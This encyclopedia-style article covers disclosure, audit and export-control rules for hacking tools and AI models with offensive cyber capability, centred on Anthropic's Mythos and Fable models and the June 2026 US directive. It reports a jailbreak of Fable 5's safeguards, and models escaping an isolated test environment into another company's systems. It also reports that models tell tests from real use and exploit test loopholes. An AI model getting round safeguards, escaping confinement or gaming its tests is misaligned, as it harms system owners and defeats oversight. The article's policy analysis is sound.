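# Transparency and audit requirements for code and AI models that can be used for hacking

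## Offensive cyber capability and the parts of a disclosure rule

Transparency and audit requirements for hacking software oblige someone, usually the maker of a program or an AI model, to disclose specified information to a specified audience and let someone check it. They cover software with an *offensive cyber capability*, which is the ability to find flaws in computer systems and use them to break in or do damage. For decades, such software consisted of specialist tools that security testers, police forces and spies buy, but it now also includes general-purpose AI models. Parts of such rules already exist in export law, government purchasing, AI legislation and the practices of security researchers, but the people who write them often use the same words for different things.

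### Terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or a cryptographic method that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. An *N-day* is a known vulnerability that many machines still have because the patch has not reached them.

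An AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself and sells access. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*. To carry out an attack, a model also needs a *harness* (some authors write "scaffold"), the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions.

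A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from helping with harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. SC Media reported that Claude Fable, a model from the US developer Anthropic, keeps the abilities of a more restricted model called Mythos but has safeguards that block cybersecurity requests or hand them to a weaker model.

Something is *dual-use* if it serves both defence and attack, or both civil and military ends. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers support, told a US House subcommittee that the cyber capabilities of general-purpose models are "inherently dual-use" (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

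### One flaw, from discovery to patch

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and people run firewalls on it. In 1998 its programmers added a feature to the code that handles TCP, the protocol computers use to send each other numbered packets of data and confirm which ones arrived. The new code checked only one end of a range of numbers, and the flaw remained for 27 years. The missing check was almost harmless by itself, but combined with a second mistake, it allowed a stranger on the network to crash an OpenBSD machine repeatedly.

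Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, found the OpenBSD vulnerability in early 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, started the model in a simple harness and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model first scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and each copy of the model then took a different file. Each copy read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test it, and either reported no bug or wrote a report with a working demonstration. A final copy judged whether the report was real and worth pursuing. Human experts validate the most severe findings before Anthropic sends them to a program's maintainers, and the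 OpenBSD maintainers have since issued a patch.

An attacker would have done exactly the same work up to the moment of the report, and would want the same demonstration that convinces a maintainer. The only difference is where the report goes. The patch does not fully remove the risk, because it shows a careful reader where the old version was weak. Carlini and colleagues also had the model build exploits for N-days, which are vulnerabilities that are already publicly known. They did not train it for hacking. General gains in coding and reasoning made it better at both patching and exploiting, so a rule addressed to the makers of "hacking tools" might not have covered it.

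Finding a flaw and exploiting it remain separate skills, and Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, warns against treating them as one. The OpenBSD flaw can only cause a crash. In a program that runs virtual machines, Mythos Preview found a memory flaw but could not turn it into a working exploit. It was much more successful with flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned these into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name exploit-building as a main reason for holding the model back, above all its ability to join partial exploits into a complete attack. A developer that disclosed only how many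 vulnerabilities its model had found would leave out the ability that worried Anthropic most.

Cost figures also need careful reading. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

### Why the question became urgent

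*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises figures published in March 2026 by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency. The figures come from a lifelike simulation of an attack on a company. In the second half of 2024, even the strongest publicly available models barely got started on it. By early 2026 the leading ones got more than halfway, though none reached the end. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65.

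Anthropic and OpenAI each made their own rules for access to two models of similar ability. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave access to a group of large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before comparable models spread. An organisation with this kind of early or less restricted access is a *trusted partner*. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into it. *After Mythos, US Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its model, GPT-5.5, to every customer,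 relied on safeguards, and loosened them for people who could prove they worked in security.

Outside evidence on Mythos Preview came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practice attacks, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a different range, built around industrial control systems, where it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Neither range had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that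 the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

By December, models had solved a harder range. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The testers had turned off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the improvement since April is large. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

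People disagree about how surprising the 2026 models should have been. Meserole argues that they continued a trend that had been visible for about two years, and that policymakers missed it because information reached them poorly. Most of the evidence for that trend concerns programming scores and *finding* flaws: one in the database SQLite in 2024, then 15 and roughly 20 zero-days in two 2025 projects. The leap that Anthropic reported was in *exploiting* flaws. Both accounts can be right, and a public that saw only the evidence on programming and finding flaws would have had little warning of the leap in exploiting them.

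Real attackers do not need the best model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded (Woodward and Rogoyski). A year later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It saw no new kinds of weakness in them, and attributed the lower costs largely to publicly available attack frameworks combined with cheap open models (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Defenders have sped up as well. The NCSC says the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

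### Transparency and auditability

*Transparency* is the release of specified information to a specified audience. The audience may be the public or a single regulator, so a confidential filing counts. A system or claim is *auditable* if an independent party can check it against evidence. A developer can publish a great deal without making any of it auditable. For example, a company that publishes its model's success rate on a hacking test is being transparent about the rate, but the rate is auditable only if someone independent of the company can use the model or the test records to work it out again.

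People often say "transparent" when they mean *open*. Code or a model is open if anyone can obtain the source code or the weights. A company can be very transparent about a model without releasing its weights. The UK Government encourages its departments to publish new source code by default, and accepts that attackers can read it too. When it tried out frontier models for defence, it found that publishing code had helped, because teams could give public code to the model's developer with almost no extra review.

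*Explainability* is the degree to which a person can understand why a system produced a given output. An audit of offensive capability does not require it. For example, AISI can count how often a model takes over a network without knowing why the model tried one attack before another.

*Accountability* means that an identifiable party must answer for what happens and bear the consequences. Information helps with this but does not assign the duty, and with AI it is easy to assign it to the wrong party. For *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a bug-finding harness around a very small model and planted nine weaknesses. The full system found all nine. Without the harness's hand-made components, the same model confirmed none by causing a crash and cited the right line of code for two. The capability came mostly from the harness. Riegler and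 colleagues argue that whoever builds the harness should have to assess it, and that this person does not fit clearly into any of the roles in EU law (provider, deployer, distributor, importer). Their evidence is one experiment on one target with planted flaws, but Uren describes a result that supports it. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used a harness with older commercial and open-weight models to find bugs that Mythos had found. A rule that covers only the developers of the strongest models would not require anyone to disclose anything about such a system.

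### The four parts of a rule

Any disclosure rule has to settle what the maker shows, to whom, when, and how somebody checks it. The candidates for the first part are a mixed lot:

- Source code, for conventional tools. A reader can see what the program does, and then also has the program.
- Weights. An inspector who holds them can run any test. A thief who holds them can strip out the safeguards.
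- Test results, on which more below.
- Safeguards: what they block, and how often they fail. Too much detail becomes a guide to getting past them.
- Usage logs, the records of who asked the model for what. They are the best evidence of actual misuse, and they are full of customers' secrets.
- Flaws that the model has found in other people's software.
- Incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.
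- The regulator's own criteria. A rule can bind the government as well. US Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" by a classified threshold for cyber capability, so the public cannot see where the line runs.

Test results may be the easiest part of a disclosure rule to get wrong, because scores depend on the test settings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored twelve out of twelve, but with safeguards off, no defenders and a head start, and the score means little without those details. Settings can also lower a score. In a separate set of measurements, the AI Security Institute limited how much text each model could process and used a simple harness, and it says that this understates what the models can do. Riegler and colleagues cite work in which a single model's pass rate on one benchmark ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on the harness. A rule that requires test results therefore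 also has to require the model version, the harness, the budget, the state of the safeguards and the number of attempts, because without them even honest results from two developers can't be compared.

Whether information is safe to disclose depends on who receives it. A zero-day should go to the software's maintainer first, because publishing it before the patch lets anyone else exploit it. Government testers can see a safeguard's weak points that the public should not. Customers need to know about an incident that exposed their data, but they don't need the model's weights.

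Timing matters because some information becomes less useful over time and some becomes less dangerous. A test result that arrives after release comes too late to stop it. The details of a flaw become much safer to publish once most machines have the patch. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, since models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A rule therefore shouldn't rely only on disclosure in the weeks before release, and also needs later deadlines for logs and incidents.

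Someone can check a disclosure by rerunning the test, comparing the filing with the underlying records, or trying to break the safeguard, but often nobody does. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most such risk management is still voluntary.

### Three hard cases

An open-weight model whose developer does not disclose its training data is only partly auditable, even though it is open in the ordinary sense. Anyone can download it and measure how well it hacks and how quickly its safeguards can be removed. Governments test such models too. AISI and its US counterpart jointly assessed the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. But if the model reproduces a known exploit, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it worked the exploit out or memorized it, because the exploit may have been in the training data. Carlini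 and colleagues turned to zero-days for this reason, since a model cannot remember a flaw that nobody had found. Outsiders also cannot determine from the weights alone whether the developer trained the model on a competitor's outputs.

A developer can keep a model closed to the public but let an inspector test it. The public cannot download Mythos Preview, for example, but AISI could use it to attack a simulated network and count the steps. After a US export directive took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", Riegler and colleagues report. Only people with access could check the claims, so everyone else has to decide whether to trust the tester's verdict. The type of access also limits the audit. An inspector who can only send prompts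 to a model cannot learn anything certain about its training data or who else has been using it.

The third case is a published report that nobody can verify, and Carlini and colleagues come close to writing one. They say Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. More than 99 per cent of its findings had no patch when they wrote, so they withheld the details and conceded that this made some claims "difficult to verify". In the meantime they published *cryptographic commitments*, short codes that each fix a secret text without revealing it. They promised to replace each code with the document itself no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting the flaw. Anyone can then confirm that Anthropic had that text in April and has not changed it since, but readers need the document and the software to check whether the flaw is real or serious.

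So part of the report was due to become auditable on a schedule, which is much better than nothing. The headline figure of more than a thousand further critical flaws has weaker support. It relies on 198 reports that outside contractors, paid by Anthropic, reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues extend that agreement to the unreviewed findings, but they also say they send the most severe findings for human review. If the 198 were selected that way, they are not a random sample, and extending the results to the rest is a guess, though perhaps a good one. A rule could have required a random sample and an independent reviewer without revealing any zero-days.

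The table shows how the four parts of the rule would apply to Kestrel, an imagined closed model that can build exploits. Its developer sells access to it over the internet. The deadlines are illustrative.

| What the developer or government shows | To whom | When | Who checks, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test results, with harness, budget and safeguard settings | Government testers in full; the public in summary | 30 days before release | Testers rerun a sample of the tests on Kestrel |
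| How the safeguards work and how often they fail | Government testers | Before release and after each major change | Testers try to get past them |
| Flaws Kestrel finds in other people's software | The maintainer; later the public | At once; publication after a patch or a deadline | The maintainer reproduces the flaw; a commitment fixes the text until publication |
| Usage logs | An auditor bound to secrecy | Twice a year | The auditor, not the developer, picks the sample |
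| Incidents | The regulator and anyone harmed | Within three days | The regulator compares the report with the logs |
| The threshold that brought Kestrel under the rule | The developer; a legislative committee if the threshold is secret | Before testing starts | The committee reviews how officials applied it |

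## Export controls on hacking tools and AI models

Export controls forbid companies from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without their government's permission. Governments use them to keep weapons and dual-use products away from buyers they distrust. The controls also require disclosure, because applicants have to describe their product and name their buyer.

### What a licence application shows

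A company that wants to sell phone-hacking software to a foreign police force first looks for the product on the *control list*, a public catalogue in which each entry has a code and a technical description. If an entry fits, the company applies for a licence and tells officials what the product does, what it costs, who will receive it and why. The buyer usually signs an *end-user statement*, a promise to use the product for the declared purpose and not to pass it on. Officials grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a duty to report each delivery. The exporter must keep its records for inspection, for at least five years under both US and EU rules.

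Officials therefore learn a good deal before the sale, but they seldom see source code. After the sale, they rely largely on the buyer's promise. The public can read the control list but not the export license applications, which US law generally keeps confidential.

Governments can loosen or tighten this procedure. A *licence exception* lets an exporter ship a listed product without applying for a licence, provided it meets published conditions. The exporter itself judges whether it does. US officials can also send a company an *is-informed letter*, which privately tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the US Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China,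 often before it issued broader public rules.

### The definition of intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of some forty states that agree on common control lists, which each member then writes into its own law. In December 2013 they added tools connected with "intrusion software". Campaign groups had warned that repressive governments were using such tools to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters, as Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* recounts. WSGR, a law firm, sets out the definition as it appears in US rules. A program has to meet all of these conditions:

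- Someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as a sandbox that confines a program to a small part of the machine.
- The tools or countermeasures belong to a computer or a "network-capable device", which includes phones and smart meters.
- It takes data from the device or changes data on it, or it diverts a running program from its normal path so that the program carries out instructions from outside.
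- It is not on the list of exclusions: debuggers, tools for reverse engineering, software that runs virtual machines, copy protection, and asset-tracking software that an owner, administrator or manufacturer installs.

Malware that meets the definition does not itself need an export licence. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains that the control applies to the software that creates, delivers and instructs the malware. For example, a spyware company sells its customer an implant, which ends up on the victim's phone, and a server and console, which the operator uses to build the implant, send it out and read the data it returns. The server and console need a licence, but the implant does not.

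There are good practical reasons to control the console rather than the implant. Implants cross borders on infected phones, and antivirus companies constantly exchange samples of them, so a control on the implant would turn victims and defenders into exporters. A console has a seller, a buyer and a contract that an official can examine. The drafters also wanted to separate surveillance products from exploits. An earlier Just Security article gives FinFisher, which was marketed to secret police agencies, as an example of the products they had in mind, and notes that such systems take much more labour and supporting software to build than exploits do.

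One entry on the list did not maintain this separation, because it also controls "technology" for the *development* of intrusion software. In export law, technology means technical information, which can include a researcher's explanation of how to exploit a flaw.

### The 2015 US draft and its repair

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, published a draft US version of the controls in May 2015 (BIS, 2015). The draft would have required licence applicants to send a letter explaining their product's technical capabilities, and BIS could have asked for the source code behind the controlled functions. BIS also planned to refuse licences by default for any product that contained or supported zero-day exploits.

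Security researchers objected strongly. Someone in Texas who found a flaw in a German product might have needed a licence before explaining it to the maker. A company under attack might have needed one to discuss the attack with its own office abroad, or even with a foreign colleague in the same office. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a *deemed export*). Licences take weeks, and the attack would have continued in the meantime. Derasat's *Why an Arms Control Pact Has Security Experts Up in Arms* adds that the wording could also cover tools that professionals use to test their clients' defences. That same year, HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was difficult to comply with Japan's version of the rules.

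Some of the alarm arose because readers mistook the definition of intrusion software for the control itself. The campaign group Access Now points out that the controlled items are listed separately, which made this mistake easy. But the problem with "technology" was real. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who joined the US team that renegotiated the text, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the 2013 language unintentionally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

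BIS abandoned the draft, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members. The members first narrowed the wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software to what a later Wassenaar Arrangement presentation calls "command and control". In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Both exemptions apply only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or handling the incident, or for coordinating that work.

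The US version followed in October 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paired the new control with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which covers most destinations. ACE does not cover embargoed countries, most government buyers in countries the US regards as security risks, or any sale where the exporter has reason to know someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, and BIS adjusted ACE that May after public comments.

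ACE removed most of the burden on defenders, but it also removed most of the information that officials would have collected under the 2015 draft. An exporter who meets the conditions doesn't apply for a licence, so officials may never learn of the sale unless they later inspect the company's records.

### Three items put through the definition

A *penetration-testing framework* is a toolkit for breaking into a client's network with the client's consent. Many frameworks generate small programs that evade antivirus software and carry out the tester's commands. Those programs are intrusion software, so a commercial framework specially designed to generate and command them falls under the control, though a US company can usually export it under ACE. A free framework whose code anyone can download is generally exempt because the rules exclude published software. An official might therefore review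 an application for one sale of a commercial framework but receive no notice of thousands of downloads of a free one that does the same job.

Suppose a researcher writes a short program that escapes from a browser's sandbox and runs a harmless command, then emails it to the browser's maker with an explanation. The program meets the definition of intrusion software, but the list does not control such software itself. Her explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, so it could have needed a licence under the 2013 text. Since 2017 it has been exempt because the maker is responsible for fixing the flaw. The exemption would not cover the same email sent to a broker who buys exploits for a government.

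Export controls apply most clearly to commercial spyware. Access Now uses the catalogues and manuals of FinFisher and the Italian company Hacking Team to show how the control entries apply. The implant hides from security software and copies the victim's data, and the controls cover the system that delivers and operates it. The maker needs a licence to export that system, but the licensing process gives information only to the government that grants the licence, which may want the sale to go ahead.

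General-purpose AI models fit the definition badly. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for hacking, so it is hard to call the model "specially designed" for it. It would be much easier to apply the control to a harness built to write exploits.

### What reaches the public

Under EU Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, a member state can require an export licence for surveillance tools that are not on any control list if they may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters must tell the authorities if their own checks reveal that a buyer intends such a use.

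The European Commission must also publish an annual report with separate figures on surveillance tools. The report gives the number of export license applications for each kind of item, the member states that handled them, the destinations, and the decisions. The regulation does not require it to name the seller or the agency that bought the tool, or to describe what the tool can do. Member states can also withhold commercially sensitive details.

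The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, deals with the wider market in commercial hacking tools. Its code of practice for states, published in April 2025, builds on four principles: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. More than twenty states have endorsed it. The code is voluntary and creates no inspector, so states that endorse it do not have to prove that they follow it.

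A lawsuit forced more disclosure than either of these. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells the spyware Pegasus to governments under Israeli export licences. WhatsApp sued it in California in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO resisted giving up evidence, partly by arguing that Israeli law restricted what it could hand over. In February 2024 the judge ordered it to produce information on the full functions of the relevant spyware, but let it withhold its customers' names. NSO then made the code available only to Israeli citizens inside Israel, so WhatsApp's American lawyers could make little use of it. In December 2024 the judge sanctioned NSO for this and found it liable. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the punitive part to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

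WhatsApp never received the code in a usable form. Sworn testimony supplied some of the missing information, including evidence that NSO kept using WhatsApp to install spyware after the suit began. A licensing office usually has only the seller's description to rely on. The court could question employees under oath and punish a refusal, but the case took five years and could only start after someone had attacked the users.

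### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of AI models under export control for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, and it let companies headquartered in the US or certain allied countries export weights under a licence exception. BIS also set security conditions for storing the most advanced US weights abroad.

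The threshold was based on the amount of computation used in training, so officials would have learned from a licence application where the weights were going but little about how well the model could hack. The rule also did not cover foreign customers who used a model over the internet, since the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. No replacement was in place by June 2026, when the Commerce Department wanted to stop foreigners from using two AI models.

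### The directive of June 12, 2026

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) covers the first days of the episode, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) covers its end:

- On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.
- On the evening of June 11 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.
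- On June 12 officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. The letter followed at about 5:20 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.
- On June 26 Commerce let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

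The government had advance notice of the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had not objected. The Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) quotes a person close to the company who said officials had approved it.

Commerce did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any "foreign person" access, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own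 foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for all users.

The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a power to require licences where a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not use the intrusion-software entries. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's servers is not an export, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that a Fable user never receives the model's weights or source code. The government's best reply is probably that remote access allows *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. No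 court decided the point.

Amazon's findings are also disputed. Anthropic says the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Moussouris, who was shown the report by Anthropic, writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If so, the report contained no zero-days. She considers the behaviour ordinary defensive work and thinks removing it would make the model worse at repairing software.

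Anthropic objected on the night of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It had received only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every release in the industry. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The statement mentions only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The exploit demonstration first appears in the June 30 post. If Anthropic already knew about the demonstration on the first night, it should have mentioned it then, because building exploits was the skill that had most worried the company in April.

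### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials had reasons to take the warning seriously. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and had said that safeguards made Fable 5 fit for general use. Then a company that was both an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers reported a way to bypass them. Even if the demonstration was minor, it might have pointed to a larger gap, and nobody could rule that out quickly. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, which left export control as a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both his account and Anthropic's.

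Anyone with an account could have tried the same bypass while officials deliberated, and a public order that described it would have taught it to more people. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, finds no other power that the government could have used as quickly, and argues that European authorities would also have felt pressure to act on such a warning. The government may also have had secret intelligence. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

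This supports a short pause and keeping the technique secret, but it does not explain why officials gave no written evidence to Anthropic, the only party that could fix the flaw. The criteria did not have to be secret either, since officials can describe the level of ability that worries them without describing a jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level set by Mythos. That may be true of their overall ability, but Anthropic's comparison suggests that Amazon's results could not show it.

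Nationality was also a poor filter. Christakis points out that the order did not apply to an American criminal, while a French defender of critical infrastructure lost access.

### The lifting and its conditions

Commerce and Anthropic negotiated the removal of the controls in private. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. He listed the approved organisations in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When he lifted the controls on June 30, he cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

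According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter gives no criteria for doing that and no right to a hearing or an appeal, and the exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. The law firm represented a customer suing over the directive, so it was not neutral, but it quotes the letter directly. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) likewise describes a resolution reached "outside of public view".

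Anthropic published more than Commerce did. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised government testers early access to future models and their safeguards, and it began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic reported the government testers' favourable verdict on the safeguards in the same post, so the public is relying on the tested company for that result.

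### What each side could have checked

Before sending the letter, Commerce could have had its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation run Amazon's tasks on other models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that assessing models was the centre's job. He also said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not released a comparison like Anthropic's. Such a comparison might have changed the decision. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

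In a letter dated June 18, four members of Congress from both parties had already written what amounts to an audit plan (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked Commerce which tests supported the decision, who had prepared them, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had judged all models by one standard. They also asked when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic and what would persuade them to lift the order. Commerce could have answered most of these questions without revealing the bypass, and the rest in the classified briefing that the members offered to attend.

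Anthropic could have searched its logs to see whether anyone besides Amazon's researchers had used the technique, and for what. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and the model had been public for only three days. The results would have been better evidence of actual danger than either side's argument about what the model could do in principle. Anthropic reports no such search in either of its posts.

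Amazon could have published its results without disclosing the method. It declined to discuss its dealings with the government, so outsiders had to rely on either officials who would not describe the report or a company with a strong interest in calling it minor.

Customers could check almost nothing. Their best chance was a lawsuit in which Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A judge might have ordered the department to produce its evidence, at least in private. Legion dropped the case after the controls ended (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

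## How to decide which models and tools are covered

Every disclosure rule needs a *trigger*, a test for who must comply. Export law uses the definition of intrusion software, which fits spyware well but general-purpose AI models badly. AI laws and company policies use other triggers: how much computation went into training a model, how much money its developer makes, how well the model can be used for hacking, what its developer built it for, and what people do with it.

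Applying each trigger to the same three imagined products makes the triggers easier to compare. A start-up has trained a small AI model only to find security flaws. A large developer sells a general-purpose model with safeguards, much like Fable 5. A software company sells a harness without a model, and each customer plugs in its own.

### Training compute and revenue

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for every *token* (a word or part of a word) of training text. If the start-up's model has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training took about 7 × 10^22 operations.

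Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is weaker than expected for its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

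California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both set the compute threshold for covered models at 10^26 operations. Both put extra duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It originally used compute to identify large developers too, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test. An earlier version of the California bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

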